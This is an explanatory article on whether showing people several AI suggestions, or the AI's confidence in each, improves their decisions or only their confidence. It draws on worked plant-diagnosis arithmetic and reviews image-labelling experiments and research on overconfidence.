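# Does Showing People Several AI Suggestions Improve Their Decisions or Only Their Confidence?

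## What is measured when an AI offers several options

Many computer systems suggest an answer and leave the decision to a person. One may suggest a diagnosis to a doctor, or a match for a photographed face to a police officer. The designer has to choose whether the system shows only the answer it rates most likely or several candidates, and whether it shows how likely each one is. The right answer is more likely to be among five candidates than to be the top one, but the person still has to pick it out. Someone who has looked through five candidates may be more confident in their choice without being right more often.

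The number of suggestions an AI shows changes the task a person has to do. Suppose a worker at a plant clinic receives a photograph of a spotted tomato leaf and has to name the disease. With no suggestion, the worker studies the leaf and writes "early blight". With one, "Septoria leaf spot" appears beside the photograph, and the worker accepts it or writes something else. With five, the screen lists Septoria leaf spot, early blight, bacterial spot, target spot and late blight, and the worker has to compare them and consider whether the right name is there at all.

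### The terms, with numbers

The k answers that an AI rates most likely make up its *top-k list*, so the five names above are a top-5 list, and the AI's single best answer is its *top-1*. *Coverage* is how often the list includes the correct answer. If the AI examines 100 leaves and ranks the true disease first for 60 of them and in the first five for 85, its coverage is 60% for the top-1 and 85% for the top-5. Coverage never falls as the list grows, so high coverage doesn't by itself make a list useful. A list of every known tomato disease has 100% coverage but is no more help to the worker than a manual. A method called conformal prediction varies the length of the list, making it longer when the AI is less sure, so that it includes the correct answer at a chosen average rate. The person's choice of one answer from the list is the *selection step*, which can be affected by *anchoring*,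 a pull towards whatever the person saw first.

*Calibration* is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) gives the usual test, which is that about 70% of the answers to which a person assigns a probability of 70% should be correct. People tend to be overconfident. In the studies the paper reviews, only about 75% of the answers that people rated 90% likely were correct, and people were wrong on about a fifth of the answers they called certain.

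*Overconfidence* is a cruder measure, average confidence minus average accuracy when that difference is positive. A worker who reports 80% confidence on average and gets 65% of the leaves right is overconfident by 15 points. A worker can be badly calibrated without being overconfident. If the worker says 60% for half the leaves and 90% for the rest, and is right on 75% of each half, average confidence equals average accuracy, but the stated confidence doesn't help identify which answers to double-check.

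*Perceived difficulty* is how hard people say the task was, whatever their score. Suppose two groups each diagnose 70 out of 100 leaves correctly, but the group with a list rates the difficulty at 3 out of 7 and the group without one rates it at 5. The list has made the work feel easier, which might be a benefit in itself, but it has not made the diagnoses more accurate.

*Over-reliance* means following the AI when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, measured both as rates. Their participants judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, helped by an AI that was right on 15 and wrong on 5. Someone who follows 3 of the 5 wrong answers has an over-reliance of 60%, and if they also reject 3 of the 15 correct answers, their under-reliance is 20%. With only two possible answers, these rates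 determine the score. This person accepts 12 correct answers and rejects 2 wrong ones, so they score 14 out of 20. The rates don't determine the score when there are dozens of diseases to choose from, because a worker can reject one wrong disease and write down another.

These definitions suit a single recommendation but are hard to apply to a list of five. A worker who picks the fourth name has rejected the AI's top answer but still followed its list. It seems best to count two errors separately: choosing the top answer when it is wrong, and choosing any answer from a list that does not contain the right one. A longer list omits the right answer less often, but when it does, people may be more likely to choose from it anyway, because a list of five looks complete.

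### Answer, advice, answer again

To measure how advice affects a decision, experimenters usually ask for the decision twice. For example, a participant diagnoses a disease unaided, sees the AI's suggestion, and then answers again. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, describes why the first answer is needed. Someone whose final answer agrees with the AI may have judged the advice to be good or may have already had that answer in mind. If the final answer is wrong, it also matters whether the advice caused the error or the person would have been wrong anyway.

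Suppose the worker alone gets 50 of the 100 leaves right: 42 of the 60 that the program also gets right, and 8 of the 40 that it gets wrong. On 18 leaves, the program is right and the worker is not. After seeing the single suggestion, the worker switches to the correct answer on 15 of those 18. On the 8 leaves where only the worker was right, the worker keeps the correct answer on 6 and switches to the program's wrong answer on 2. If nothing else changes, the final score is 42 + 15 + 6, or 63.

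*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two rates that can be calculated from this procedure. Relative AI reliance is the share of correctable errors that the person corrects, here 15 out of 18, or 83%. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that the person keeps when the advice is wrong, here 6 out of 8, or 75%. Both rates exclude every leaf on which the first answer and the advice agreed, because in those cases nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

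Lu and colleagues chose not to use these rates. They pointed out that in much real work the recommendation is on the screen from the start and nobody records an independent answer first. They also thought that cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's are informative, because a person who abandons an answer after seeing that the AI shares it must distrust the AI a good deal. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), by contrast, assumes access to the person's own prior answer, partly because giving one keeps people from relying on the recommendation without thinking for themselves. Collecting that answer helps measurement but makes the task less realistic. A worker who has just answered "early blight" may read a list of suggestions differently from one who sees the leaf and the list together, so results from one set-up may not hold in the other.

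Researchers don't even agree on what to call the outcomes. Suppose a person starts out wrong, receives correct advice and takes it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, reports that one school of measurement calls this appropriate reliance, another correct AI reliance, and a third beneficial over-reliance. So when a study reports that a display reduced over-reliance, it helps to check how the study defines the term before interpreting the number.

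### Coverage times selection

The accuracy of a person with a list follows from a division into two cases. Either the right answer is in the list or it is missing. Write C for coverage, S for the chance that the person picks the right answer when it is there, and U for the chance that the person finds it unaided when it is not. Then

accuracy = C × S + (1 − C) × U

With one suggestion, the plant clinic's figures are C = 0.60, S = 57/60 = 0.95 and U = 6/40 = 0.15. Then C × S = 0.57 and (1 − C) × U = 0.06, which add up to the 63% already counted.

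Now suppose the clinic moves to five suggestions, which raises coverage to 85%. The worker correctly identifies 2 of the 15 leaves whose disease is not listed, so U is about 0.13. The final score rises to 70% if the worker picks the right name on 68 of the 85 covered leaves (S = 0.80), but falls to 53% if the worker does so on only 51 (S = 0.60).

| What the worker sees | Coverage (C) | Right pick when listed (S) | Right answer when not listed (U) | Final accuracy |
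|---|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion | 60% | 95% | 15% | 63% |
| Five, good selection | 85% | 80% | 13% | 70% |
| Five, poor selection | 85% | 60% | 13% | 53% |

The break-even point is 61 correct picks out of 85, or about 72%. Below that, the extra coverage is not worth having.

On the 60 leaves where the program's first answer was right, the worker got 57 right with the single suggestion, and adding four rival names can only do harm. In the good case, the worker still gets 54 of these right, a loss of 3, and gains 10 among the 40 leaves where the first answer was wrong. In the bad case, the worker gets only 42 of the 60 right, no better than with no help, so the list loses 15 leaves there and gains only 5 among the other 40. A list helps when the worker can recognise a right answer that the program ranked too low, without abandoning the right answers it ranked first. Choosing among several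 options also raises a separate statistical problem, because the best-looking of several uncertain estimates tends to be an overestimate.

The formula is correct as arithmetic, but treating S and U as fixed while the list grows can lead to errors. S can usually fall further when there are more competing options. U may fall too, because the leaves that a list of five misses are probably unusual ones that people also find hard, and because advice may discourage people from looking beyond it.

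Some experimental evidence supports the discouragement. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, had 300 people plan events such as a camping trip. They gave a randomly chosen group a chatbot's plan, from which they had removed important steps without telling the participants. People who saw this plan wrote fuller plans of their own, covering 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for the others. But they included only 17.9% of the removed steps, while people who worked without advice included 24.7%. The advice was a single plan rather than several rival answers, so the result bears on U only by analogy, but the analogy is close.

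### Two comparisons

Any score for a person with AI help should be compared with the person's score alone and the AI's score alone. The *AI-alone baseline* is the accuracy of always taking the AI's first answer. At the plant clinic, this baseline is 60%, and the worker alone scores 50%.

The bad case in the table shows why a study needs both comparisons. A worker with five suggestions scores 53%, which is 3 points better than without them, so a study with only an unaided group would report that the aid worked. Yet the clinic would have reached 60% by using the program's first answer every time. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake by comparing the aided score only with the program's. If an expert scores 75% alone and 70% with the program, the aided score is well above the program's 60%, even though the program has made the expert's decisions worse.

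Older research had already found that people can do worse than the aid they are given. Sieck and Arkes (2005) asked people to judge from five cues whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide, and let them consult a statistical equation that was right 77% of the time. Across three experiments, participants seldom looked at the equation, scored below it and were highly overconfident. Ordinary feedback on their results did not fix these problems. In the last experiment, a stronger form of feedback on their calibration lowered overconfidence, and participants then used the equation more and judged better. Overconfidence was plausibly a cause of their bad decisions as well as a symptom, which is one reason to care about it even when the goal is accuracy.

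Coverage is a poor baseline because a program that includes the right name among its five suggestions 85% of the time still hasn't chosen an answer. A person who picked at random from those five names would be right 17% of the time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* proposes a fairer standard for the partnership, which is the best score anyone could reach by combining the information in the person's answer with the information in the AI's. At the plant clinic, either the worker or the program's first answer is right on 68 leaves, so a worker who always knew when to accept the program's answer would score 68% with one suggestion. The actual score of 63% is higher than either the worker or the program achieved alone, but five points below that maximum.

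### Two expectations from psychology

Older psychological research on confidence supports two opposite guesses about what showing people lists of AI suggestions will do.

Some research suggests that extra information raises confidence more than accuracy. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, including clinical psychologists and students, one patient's case history in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 five-option questions and said how sure they were. Accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing, while confidence rose from 33% to 53%. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, which adapts this staged design to people judging common illnesses, cites Oskamp's study as an example of overconfidence growing with information.

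Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found in three studies that additional information raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. Art Markman, a psychologist, reports the figures for one study in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). People who knew college football well predicted the winners of games between unnamed teams, first from 6 performance measures per team and then from 6 more at a time, up to 30. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 67%, while their average confidence rose from 68% to 79%, so their overconfidence grew from 5 points to 12. Tsai and colleagues concluded that people do not allow for their limited ability to use additional information. Markman suggests that more facts also give people more freedom to choose the ones that fit the story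 they already prefer.

The pattern also appears in other prediction and betting tasks. In *Additional information*, Collins reports a study by Paul Slovic in which people predicted horse races with 17% accuracy whether they had 5 variables or 40, but their confidence rose from 19% with 5 variables to over 30% with 40. In *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), basketball fans earned less in real bets when they knew the team names, but still believed that the names helped them.

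If a longer list of suggestions has the same effect as more football statistics, people shown five options should be more confident than people shown one, but little more accurate. This could happen because a longer list is more likely to include the worker's own first guess, right or wrong. A worker who thought "early blight" and sees it listed second may take that as further evidence for the guess. Researchers can test this with the two-step procedure by checking whether confidence rises more when the first guess is on the list than when it is absent.

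The opposite guess starts from a remedy for overconfidence that Koriat and colleagues tested. They suspected that people become overconfident because, after choosing an answer, they look for evidence for it and neglect evidence against it. In their first experiment, 73 paid volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability that they were right. They answered ten questions in the ordinary way and ten more after writing down every reason they could find for and against each answer. Among the 68 volunteers whom Koriat and colleagues could analyse, writing the reasons cut average confidence from 72.0% to 69.7% and raised accuracy from 62.9% to 66.9%, so overconfidence, the gap between the two, fell from 9.1 points to 2.8.

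A second experiment, with 200 people, tested what had caused the effect. Participants chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, presumably because people think of those anyway. Writing a contradicting reason significantly improved calibration. Overconfidence also fell from 7.4 points to 5.2, but that difference was too small to rule out chance. Writing one reason of each kind had no reliable effect. The quick version therefore had a modest effect, compared with the large effect of the laborious version.

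On this view, a list shows people the alternatives they tend to neglect. The worker who was about to write "Septoria leaf spot" now sees four other diseases that might cause the same spots, and should feel less sure and perhaps look again. Overconfidence should fall, and the task may well feel harder.

I would not lean on that prediction too heavily, though the objection has to come from the data and not from taste.

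Koriat and colleagues had volunteers search their own memories for reasons and write them down. Confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, and at 0.00 with the strength of the first reason for the rejected one. People had written out the case for the other answer but did not use it to decide how sure to be about a particular question. A list of four disease names gives no reasons and does not require people to search for any, so it may do even less to inform their confidence.

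Later attempts at similar remedies have had mixed results. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) reports that American lawyers who listed reasons why they might fail to reach their goals in a real case were no better calibrated than lawyers who did not. Hu and Simmons (2023) had people predict sports results or other participants' preferences, and asked some of them to say how likely each possible outcome was before stating their confidence. Across 10 studies, this usually increased overconfidence, contrary to the researchers' expectations, apparently because it reinforced what people already believed. An AI list with a percentage beside each option resembles these estimates, except that the user did not make them.

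*The illusion of information adequacy* is an exception among the information studies. People who received only half of the relevant information were more confident in their recommendation (0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1) than people who received all of it (0.65). When some of the first group then saw the missing half, their confidence dropped to 0.67. These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that information inflates confidence. The amount of information probably matters less than whether people can read it as support for the answer they favour or have to read it as a case for another.

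A list of suggestions can be interpreted either way, so both expectations have to be tested with actual lists. The cleanest test gives everyone the same first answer from the AI, adds the lower-ranked answers for some, and records both accuracy and confidence. A rise in confidence is a problem only if accuracy doesn't rise as much. If the plant worker's confidence rose by 7 points, the increase would be fully justified if accuracy also rose from 63% to 70%, but entirely overconfidence if accuracy stayed at 63%.

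## One suggestion or five in an image-labelling experiment

An experiment at the Missouri University of Science and Technology comes close to that test. Some participants saw an AI's best guess at what a photograph showed, and others saw the same guess with four more below it. *Communicating uncertain information from deep learning models to users*, a master's thesis (Subramanian, 2021), reports each group's accuracy, confidence and perceived difficulty.

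### Six versions of the same screen

The 286 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid online studies. Each of them looked at 24 photographs, typed what each one showed, and rated their confidence in the answer on a six-point scale from 0 to 100%. At the end, they rated the task's overall difficulty on a five-point scale.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of six groups. One group had no help, one saw the AI's top answer, and one saw that answer with a bar showing how likely the AI rated it. The other three groups saw the AI's top five answers, either in alphabetical order, as ranked by the AI, or as ranked by the AI with a bar for each. The alphabetical list lets researchers separate the effect of seeing five answers from the effect of knowing which one the AI prefers.

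The suggestions came from a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built in 2012 to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They had published 88 photographs with the network's five best answers to each. Subramanian picked 24 in which the labelled object was clearly a focus of the picture, with a mix of right and wrong suggestions.

| What participants saw | People | Exact-match accuracy | Confidence | Difficulty rating | Seconds per image |
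|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 46 | 25% | 63% | 3.8 | 21 |
| One | 49 | 46% | 71% | 3.3 | 23 |
| One, with bar | 49 | 49% | 66% | 3.2 | 18 |
| Five, alphabetical | 45 | 47% | 67% | 4.3 | 27 |
| Five, ranked | 48 | 49% | 73% | 2.7 | 23 |
| Five, ranked, with bars | 49 | 50% | 73% | 2.9 | 22 |

A single suggestion raised accuracy by 21 points, and four more suggestions raised it by another 3.

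An exact match means the typed answer was the same as the official label in ImageNet, the database of labelled photographs used to train the network. Subramanian also scored the answers in three looser ways. For a photograph labelled "nail", the synonym score accepts "metal nails", the next score also accepts something else in the picture, such as "white wall", and the loosest also accepts a broader category, such as "hardware".

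By the loosest score, people with no help were right 75% of the time, and the groups with AI help scored between 74% and 79%. Most people could tell what kind of object they were looking at, so the AI mainly gave them a more specific name. They could copy that name from the screen, which raises the exact-match score even for someone who had already recognised the object. The rise from 25% to 46% therefore overstates how much better people understood the photographs.

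### Did five suggestions beat one?

Subramanian's two statistical comparisons seem to conflict. Tukey's test compares every group with every other. Six groups make 15 pairs, and some pair could easily differ by luck, so the test requires a larger difference before counting it as reliable. All five groups with AI help did better on exact matches than the group without it, but no AI group differed reliably from another.

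The other comparison pooled the groups, comparing the 98 people who saw one suggestion, with or without a bar, with the 97 who saw five ranked suggestions. The people who saw five scored higher on every measure: 50% against 47% for exact matches, 61% against 57% with synonyms, 68% against 64% with other objects in the picture, and 79% against 75% with broader categories.

These results are compatible. The published statistics imply that exact-match scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 10 points. With fewer than 50 people in each group, two groups would need to be roughly 6 points apart to differ significantly under Tukey's test, and the largest difference between any two AI groups was 4. The test could easily have missed a real gain of 3 points, so its non-significant result is weak evidence that five suggestions are no better than one.

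The pooled result also has weaknesses. Because the researchers ran so many tests, they interpreted only results with a p-value below 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 1% of the time. The gain in exact matches does not meet that threshold, though the gains on the other three scores do. A gain of 3 points is less than one extra photograph out of 24. The analysis also adjusts for each person's confidence and perceived difficulty. Since the suggestions may have changed both, the adjustment could distort the estimate of the suggestions' effect on accuracy.

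The pooled comparison also leaves out the alphabetical group. These people saw the same five names as the people with ranked lists but scored 47%, only one percentage point above the group with one plain suggestion. They also took longer, at 27 seconds per photograph against 23. An alphabetical list doesn't show which answer the AI ranks highest, so choosing among the five is harder. If five suggestions do help, the benefit may depend on ranking them.

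Subramanian gives no AI-alone baseline for these 24 photographs, so it is unclear whether the people who saw five ranked suggestions beat it.

### Overconfident by one score, underconfident by another

Overconfidence, measured as confidence minus accuracy, differs between the scoring rules. The table below shows the gap in percentage points, and negative values mean people were underconfident.

| What participants saw | Exact match | Synonyms accepted | Other objects accepted | Broader categories accepted |
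|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 38 | 25 | 15 | −12 |
| One | 25 | 15 | 7 | −6 |
| One, with bar | 17 | 8 | 1 | −8 |
| Five, alphabetical | 20 | 9 | 1 | −9 |
| Five, ranked | 24 | 13 | 5 | −5 |
| Five, ranked, with bars | 23 | 12 | 4 | −6 |

Every group was overconfident under the strictest scoring rule and underconfident under the loosest. People rated their confidence in their own answer, and someone who typed "hardware" may have been right to feel sure that a nail is hardware. So the experiment can't show whether people were overconfident in absolute terms. Comparing groups under the same scoring rule is more informative.

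With plain text, moving from one suggestion to five ranked suggestions raised confidence by 2 points and exact-match accuracy by 3. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 25 points to 24, and it changed by no more than 2 points under any of the other rules. In the football and horse-racing studies, by contrast, extra information raised confidence much more than accuracy. The list also didn't make people doubt themselves, which it should have done if seeing four rival names works like writing down reasons against one's own answer.

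The comparison with bars is less reassuring. The exact-match gap rose from 17 points with one suggestion to 23 with five, because confidence rose from 66% to 73% while accuracy rose by only a point. Subramanian suggests that bars help people sort through a list, but that a bar beside a lone suggestion only lowers confidence, since there is no alternative to consider. This is plausible, but Subramanian reports reliable differences in confidence only between the group with no help and three of the AI groups, so the 5-point drop from adding a bar to one suggestion could be chance.

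Participants who saw the five names in the AI's order were 6 points more confident than those who saw them in alphabetical order, but only 2 points more accurate. The ranking may therefore reassure people more than it helps them, although the difference in confidence was again too small to be reliable in groups of this size. The follow-up experiment tested ranking more directly.

### Which way does the difficulty scale run?

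Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2020) first published this experiment in *Communicating Uncertain Information from Deep Learning Models in Human Machine Teams* and concluded that ranked lists make the task feel easier. Two pairwise results support this conclusion if a high rating means "difficult". Both groups with ranked lists gave lower ratings than the group with no help, and the group with a plain ranked list gave lower ratings than the alphabetical group. The difference between one suggestion (3.3) and five ranked suggestions (2.7) is not among the reliable results, so even on this reading, the experiment hasn't shown that the task feels easier with five suggestions than with one.

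This reading of the difficulty ratings may be backwards. Both the paper and the thesis describe the scale as running from "extremely difficult" to "extremely easy". If the researchers numbered the options in that order, a 5 means "extremely easy", and the people with ranked lists found the task hardest. Both publications also report that more confident people found the task more difficult, with a correlation of 0.26. People usually feel more confident on easy tasks, so this correlation would make more sense if high numbers meant "easy".

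The group averages suggest instead that high numbers meant "hard". If they meant "easy", the people with no help would have found the task easier than the people with ranked lists, despite being less accurate and less confident. The slowest group, with the alphabetical list, would have found it easiest. One explanation that fits all the results is that the researchers reversed the numbers before calculating the averages but used the original numbers for the correlation. In the follow-up, where 1 clearly meant "extremely easy", more confident people rated the task as easier. The published conclusion is therefore probably right, but someone should check the original ratings before relying on it.

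The alphabetical group's rating of 4.3 is also inconsistent with the other published results. It would bring the overall mean of the six groups to about 3.35, but the published mean is 3.2. It would also make the differences between groups far larger than the published test statistic allows. And the alphabetical group should then have differed reliably from the groups with one suggestion as well, but the researchers report no such difference. A rating of about 3.4 would fit all of these results, so the most likely explanation is that someone swapped the two digits. The correction matters because it would mean that an alphabetical list felt slightly easier than no help, which was rated 3.8, rather than harder. The alphabetical list would still have felt harder than a ranked one.

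### The same six names in the AI's order

*Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) reports a follow-up with 201 people from Prolific, using 32 of the same network's photographs, 19 of plants and 13 of animals. This time, participants chose from six names instead of typing an answer. Five names came from the AI. The researchers added the sixth, which was the right name if the AI's five didn't include it and another wrong name if they did.

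Participants saw each photograph twice, first with the six names in random order and then with the same names in the AI's order, with its best answer at the top. Each time, they chose a name and said how confident they were.

The experiment resembles the usual two-step procedure, except that all the options were on the screen from the start, so coverage was 100% both times and only the selection step could change. It can therefore measure what people gain from the AI's ranking, but not what they gain from having more suggestions.

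The ranking raised accuracy from 36% to 54%, where guessing would score about 17%, and raised confidence from 43% to 57%. Because accuracy rose more than confidence, overconfidence fell from 7 points to 3, a statistically reliable drop. This is evidence against the suspicion that a ranking mainly reassures people.

Even so, people did worse than the AI alone. Its first answer was right for 19 of the 32 photographs, or 59%, so always choosing the top name would have beaten the average participant by nearly two photographs. The right name was second for 5 photographs, third for 2 and fourth for 1. Participants could have improved on the AI's score by recognising the right name for some of those 8 and accepting the first answer for the 19 it got right. Some participants beat the AI, but on average people lost more by rejecting its correct first answers than they gained by correcting its mistakes.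 The same thing happened with Sieck and Arkes's equation for judging jurors.

No group took a second look at the photographs with the names still in random order, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again. A second look seems unlikely to account for most of an 18-point gain, especially since people spent only about 10 seconds on it, compared with 16 on the first.

The level of overconfidence is also uncertain. Participants chose a range, such as 80–99%, and the researchers recorded the lowest number in it. Someone who felt 95% sure counted as 80% sure, so the true overconfidence was probably above 7 points before the ranking and above 3 points after it. The drop in overconfidence is more reliable than either figure because the researchers scored both answers the same way.

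### Plants and animals

The overall figures combine two quite different results.

| Photographs | Accuracy, before → after | Confidence, before → after | Overconfidence, before → after | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 36% → 54% | 43% → 57% | 7 → 3 points | 59% |
| 19 plants | 27% → 50% | 39% → 53% | 12 → 3 points | 58% |
| 13 animals | 48% → 61% | 49% → 63% | 1 → 2 points | 62% |

The overconfidence figures for plants are calculated from the averages beside them. The published table lists 1 and 2 points instead, which is almost certainly a copying error, because these are the same as the animal figures and don't match the plant averages.

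With the correct figures, the whole fall in overconfidence came from the plants. People knew little about plants, rating their knowledge at 2.0 out of 6 on average, compared with 3.4 for animals. They were much too confident about the plants on the first viewing, and the AI's ranking then raised their accuracy by 23 points but their confidence by only 14. They started out with almost no overconfidence about the animals, and the ranking raised their accuracy by 13 points and their confidence by 14.

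This suggests that a ranking reduces overconfidence mainly when people know less than they think. But the comparison involves only 32 photographs, and plants differ from animals in more than how familiar people are with them.

### Adding percentages and coloured bars

On the second viewing, 102 of the participants also saw the AI's estimated probability for each name. It appeared as a percentage beside the name, with a bar coloured green for anything above 75%, yellow for 51–75%, orange for 26–50% and red for anything lower. The other 99 saw only the ranked names.

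People who saw the percentages and bars scored 57%, against 52% for those who didn't, a reliable difference. Their confidence was 58% against 56%, which could easily be chance. Overconfidence was 1 point with the display and 5 points without it, and Subramanian and colleagues suggest that this kind of display may reduce it. The evidence for that is weaker than for better accuracy. When they compared the two groups directly, they found no reliable difference in overconfidence. They found one only in a model that also adjusted for other factors, including how useful people found the AI, which the display itself could have affected.

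The display may have worked by persuading more people to take the AI's top answer. Scores among people who saw it had a standard deviation of 5 points, compared with 9 points for the others, and they clustered just below the 59% that the AI would have scored alone. This would be expected if people copied the AI more often. If they had become better at spotting its mistakes, the group should have outscored the AI. It did so for animals, but only by 63% to 62%.

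In the 2021 thesis's first experiment, bars made no reliable difference to accuracy. Those bars were a single colour, had no percentages, and had the names printed over them. The researchers changed all three features and the task for the follow-up, so the results can't show which change mattered. Other experiments on displays of AI confidence have also had mixed results.

The effect of the percentages and bars depended on how much people thought they knew. With animals, Subramanian and colleagues estimate that the display raised confidence by about 12 points among people who rated their knowledge at 1 out of 6, made no difference at a rating of 4, and lowered confidence by about 8 points at a rating of 6. Among people who saw only the ranked names, each extra point of self-rated knowledge went with about 6 points more confidence but only about 1 point more accuracy, and the difference in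 accuracy was not reliable. Self-described experts were therefore surer than their results justified, so the display probably helped by bringing their confidence closer to everyone else's.

However, people rated their knowledge after finishing the task, so the ratings may partly reflect how well they felt they had done. The experiment also did not test real expertise. None of the people who saw the percentages rated their knowledge of plants highly, and a botanist might use the percentages differently.

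### The limits of a model from 2012

The network used in both experiments is now very old, which affects how much a list can add. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their original paper) reports that the network's first answer was wrong for 37.5% of test photographs and all five of its best answers were wrong for 17.0%. Going from one suggestion to five therefore raised the share of photographs with a correct suggestion from 62.5% to 83.0%. The photographs in the follow-up were typical, with shares of 59% and 84%.

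Extra suggestions have much less room to help with current image classifiers. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ImageNet photographs, and the best classifier's first answer was right 91% of the time. Four more suggestions could add the correct answer for at most another 9% of photographs, while people who second-guess such a model could reject many more correct answers. With a better model, the 3-point gain from five suggestions might shrink or even become a loss. General-purpose chatbots leave more room for improvement because they are less accurate at this task. GPT-5.4 was right for 73% of the photographs by the original labels and 78% by corrected ones.

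Problems with the original labels are another reason to treat exact-match scores with caution. Volkov and colleagues checked the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong and that a third of the photographs had more than one correct label, so a person can fail to match the official label and still be right. The problem is probably smaller in Subramanian's experiments, which used only photographs with the labelled object clearly in focus.

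The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Subramanian nevertheless proposes using the results to design an AI system that would give transplant centres several ranked recommendations, each with a percentage, when they decide whether to use donated kidneys. Transplant staff are specialists who have to weigh, under time pressure, the consequences of using or refusing an organ. Experiments on naming plants in photographs offer little evidence about how they would use a list.

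Present-day image labelling is a closer comparison, although its lists serve a different purpose. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel ImageNet photographs with an AI's 20 most likely answers on the screen. The annotators had to name every object that belonged to one of 1,000 categories, which is more than anyone can keep in mind. The researchers acknowledge that the suggestions may have biased the annotators, but say that the suggestions also prevented many omissions. A long list makes more sense when there may be several right answers than when people have to choose one.

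The annotators later reviewed photographs on which the chatbot GPT-4o had disagreed with their labels. They saw its answer and several others without being told where each came from. In about half of the disputed cases with a single label, they replaced their own label with GPT-4o's or added GPT-4o's to it. The suggestions changed their decisions, but no comparison group worked without them, so the size of any improvement in accuracy is unknown. The researchers did not measure the annotators' confidence.

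## Showing how confident the AI is in each option

People were more accurate at naming plants and animals when they saw the AI's confidence as percentages and coloured bars, but everyone in that experiment worked with the same AI. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) tested whether the value of showing confidence depends on how good the AI is.

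### Three AIs, with and without shading

The 135 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person sorted 192 photographs, distorted to varying degrees, into 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. For every photograph, participants picked a category and marked their confidence as low, medium or high. They then saw the AI's advice, answered again and learned the right answer.

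The advice appeared on a grid of the 16 categories. For 69 participants, the grid highlighted only the AI's top answer, always in the same green. For the other 66, it coloured every category by the AI's confidence, from white for none to dark green for extreme confidence. Each participant worked with one of three versions of an image classifier. The worst scored well below the average person working alone, the middle one about the same, and the best higher.

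| AI's accuracy | People with / without shading | Effect of shading on odds of a correct final answer | Effect of shading on odds of changing the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below human | 23 / 24 | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| Near human | 23 / 24 | No reliable difference | 41% higher |
| Above human | 20 / 21 | 14% higher | 30% lower |

Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy changed by less than these percentages. If people got 70% right without the shading, the shading would lower their score to about 65% with the worst AI and raise it to about 73% with the best. The two decreases in the table are probably overstated. Their confidence intervals fit much better if the researchers calculated how much higher the odds were without shading than with it, in which case the true decreases in the odds are about 19% and 23%.

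In all six groups, people's final answers were more accurate on average than their first ones. Even the worst AI helped, although it helped less with the shading.

Participants changed their answers less often when they had felt sure of them, but Tejeda Lemus and colleagues do not report whether the shading affected confidence. They also did not measure perceived difficulty, so the experiment is evidence only about accuracy and reliance.

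### More options and more information about each

The shading showed people more of the AI's candidate answers and also showed how likely the AI rated each one. Either change could have caused the results.

The shading also makes the figures on reliance hard to interpret. Someone who first answered "cat" and sees only "dog" highlighted can keep "cat" or accept "dog". With the shading, the same person might notice a paler green on "bear" and choose that. This counts as changing the first answer, even though the person rejected the AI's top suggestion. So the 56% rise with the worst AI could mean that people trusted it more, or only that they saw more alternatives.

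Two extra groups would separate the effect of showing the AI's confidence from the effect of showing several answers. One would see only the top answer, in a shade that showed the AI's confidence, and the other would see several likely answers, all in the same shade of green. Even then, the number of coloured squares would hint at the AI's confidence, because more categories count as likely when the AI is less sure.

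Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the worst AI's shading misled people because that AI's confidence was furthest from its accuracy. They could not test this, since their three AIs differed in both accuracy and calibration.

### What makes a confidence score useful

An AI's confidence scores, like a person's, should be calibrated. They should also have *discrimination*, meaning that correct answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

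Suppose the plant clinic is choosing between two programs. Program A is right on 60 of 100 leaves and scores every answer at 60%. Program B is right on 55. It scores 50 of its answers at 90% and gets 45 of them right, and it scores the other 50 at 20% and gets 10 right. Both programs are perfectly calibrated, but only B's scores discriminate between right and wrong answers.

The worker identifies half the leaves correctly without help, so the best strategy with program A is to accept every answer, which gives 60 correct. With program B, the worker accepts the 50 high-scoring answers, of which 45 are correct, and judges the other 50 leaves alone, getting 25 right. That gives 70 correct in total, even though program B is less accurate than program A.

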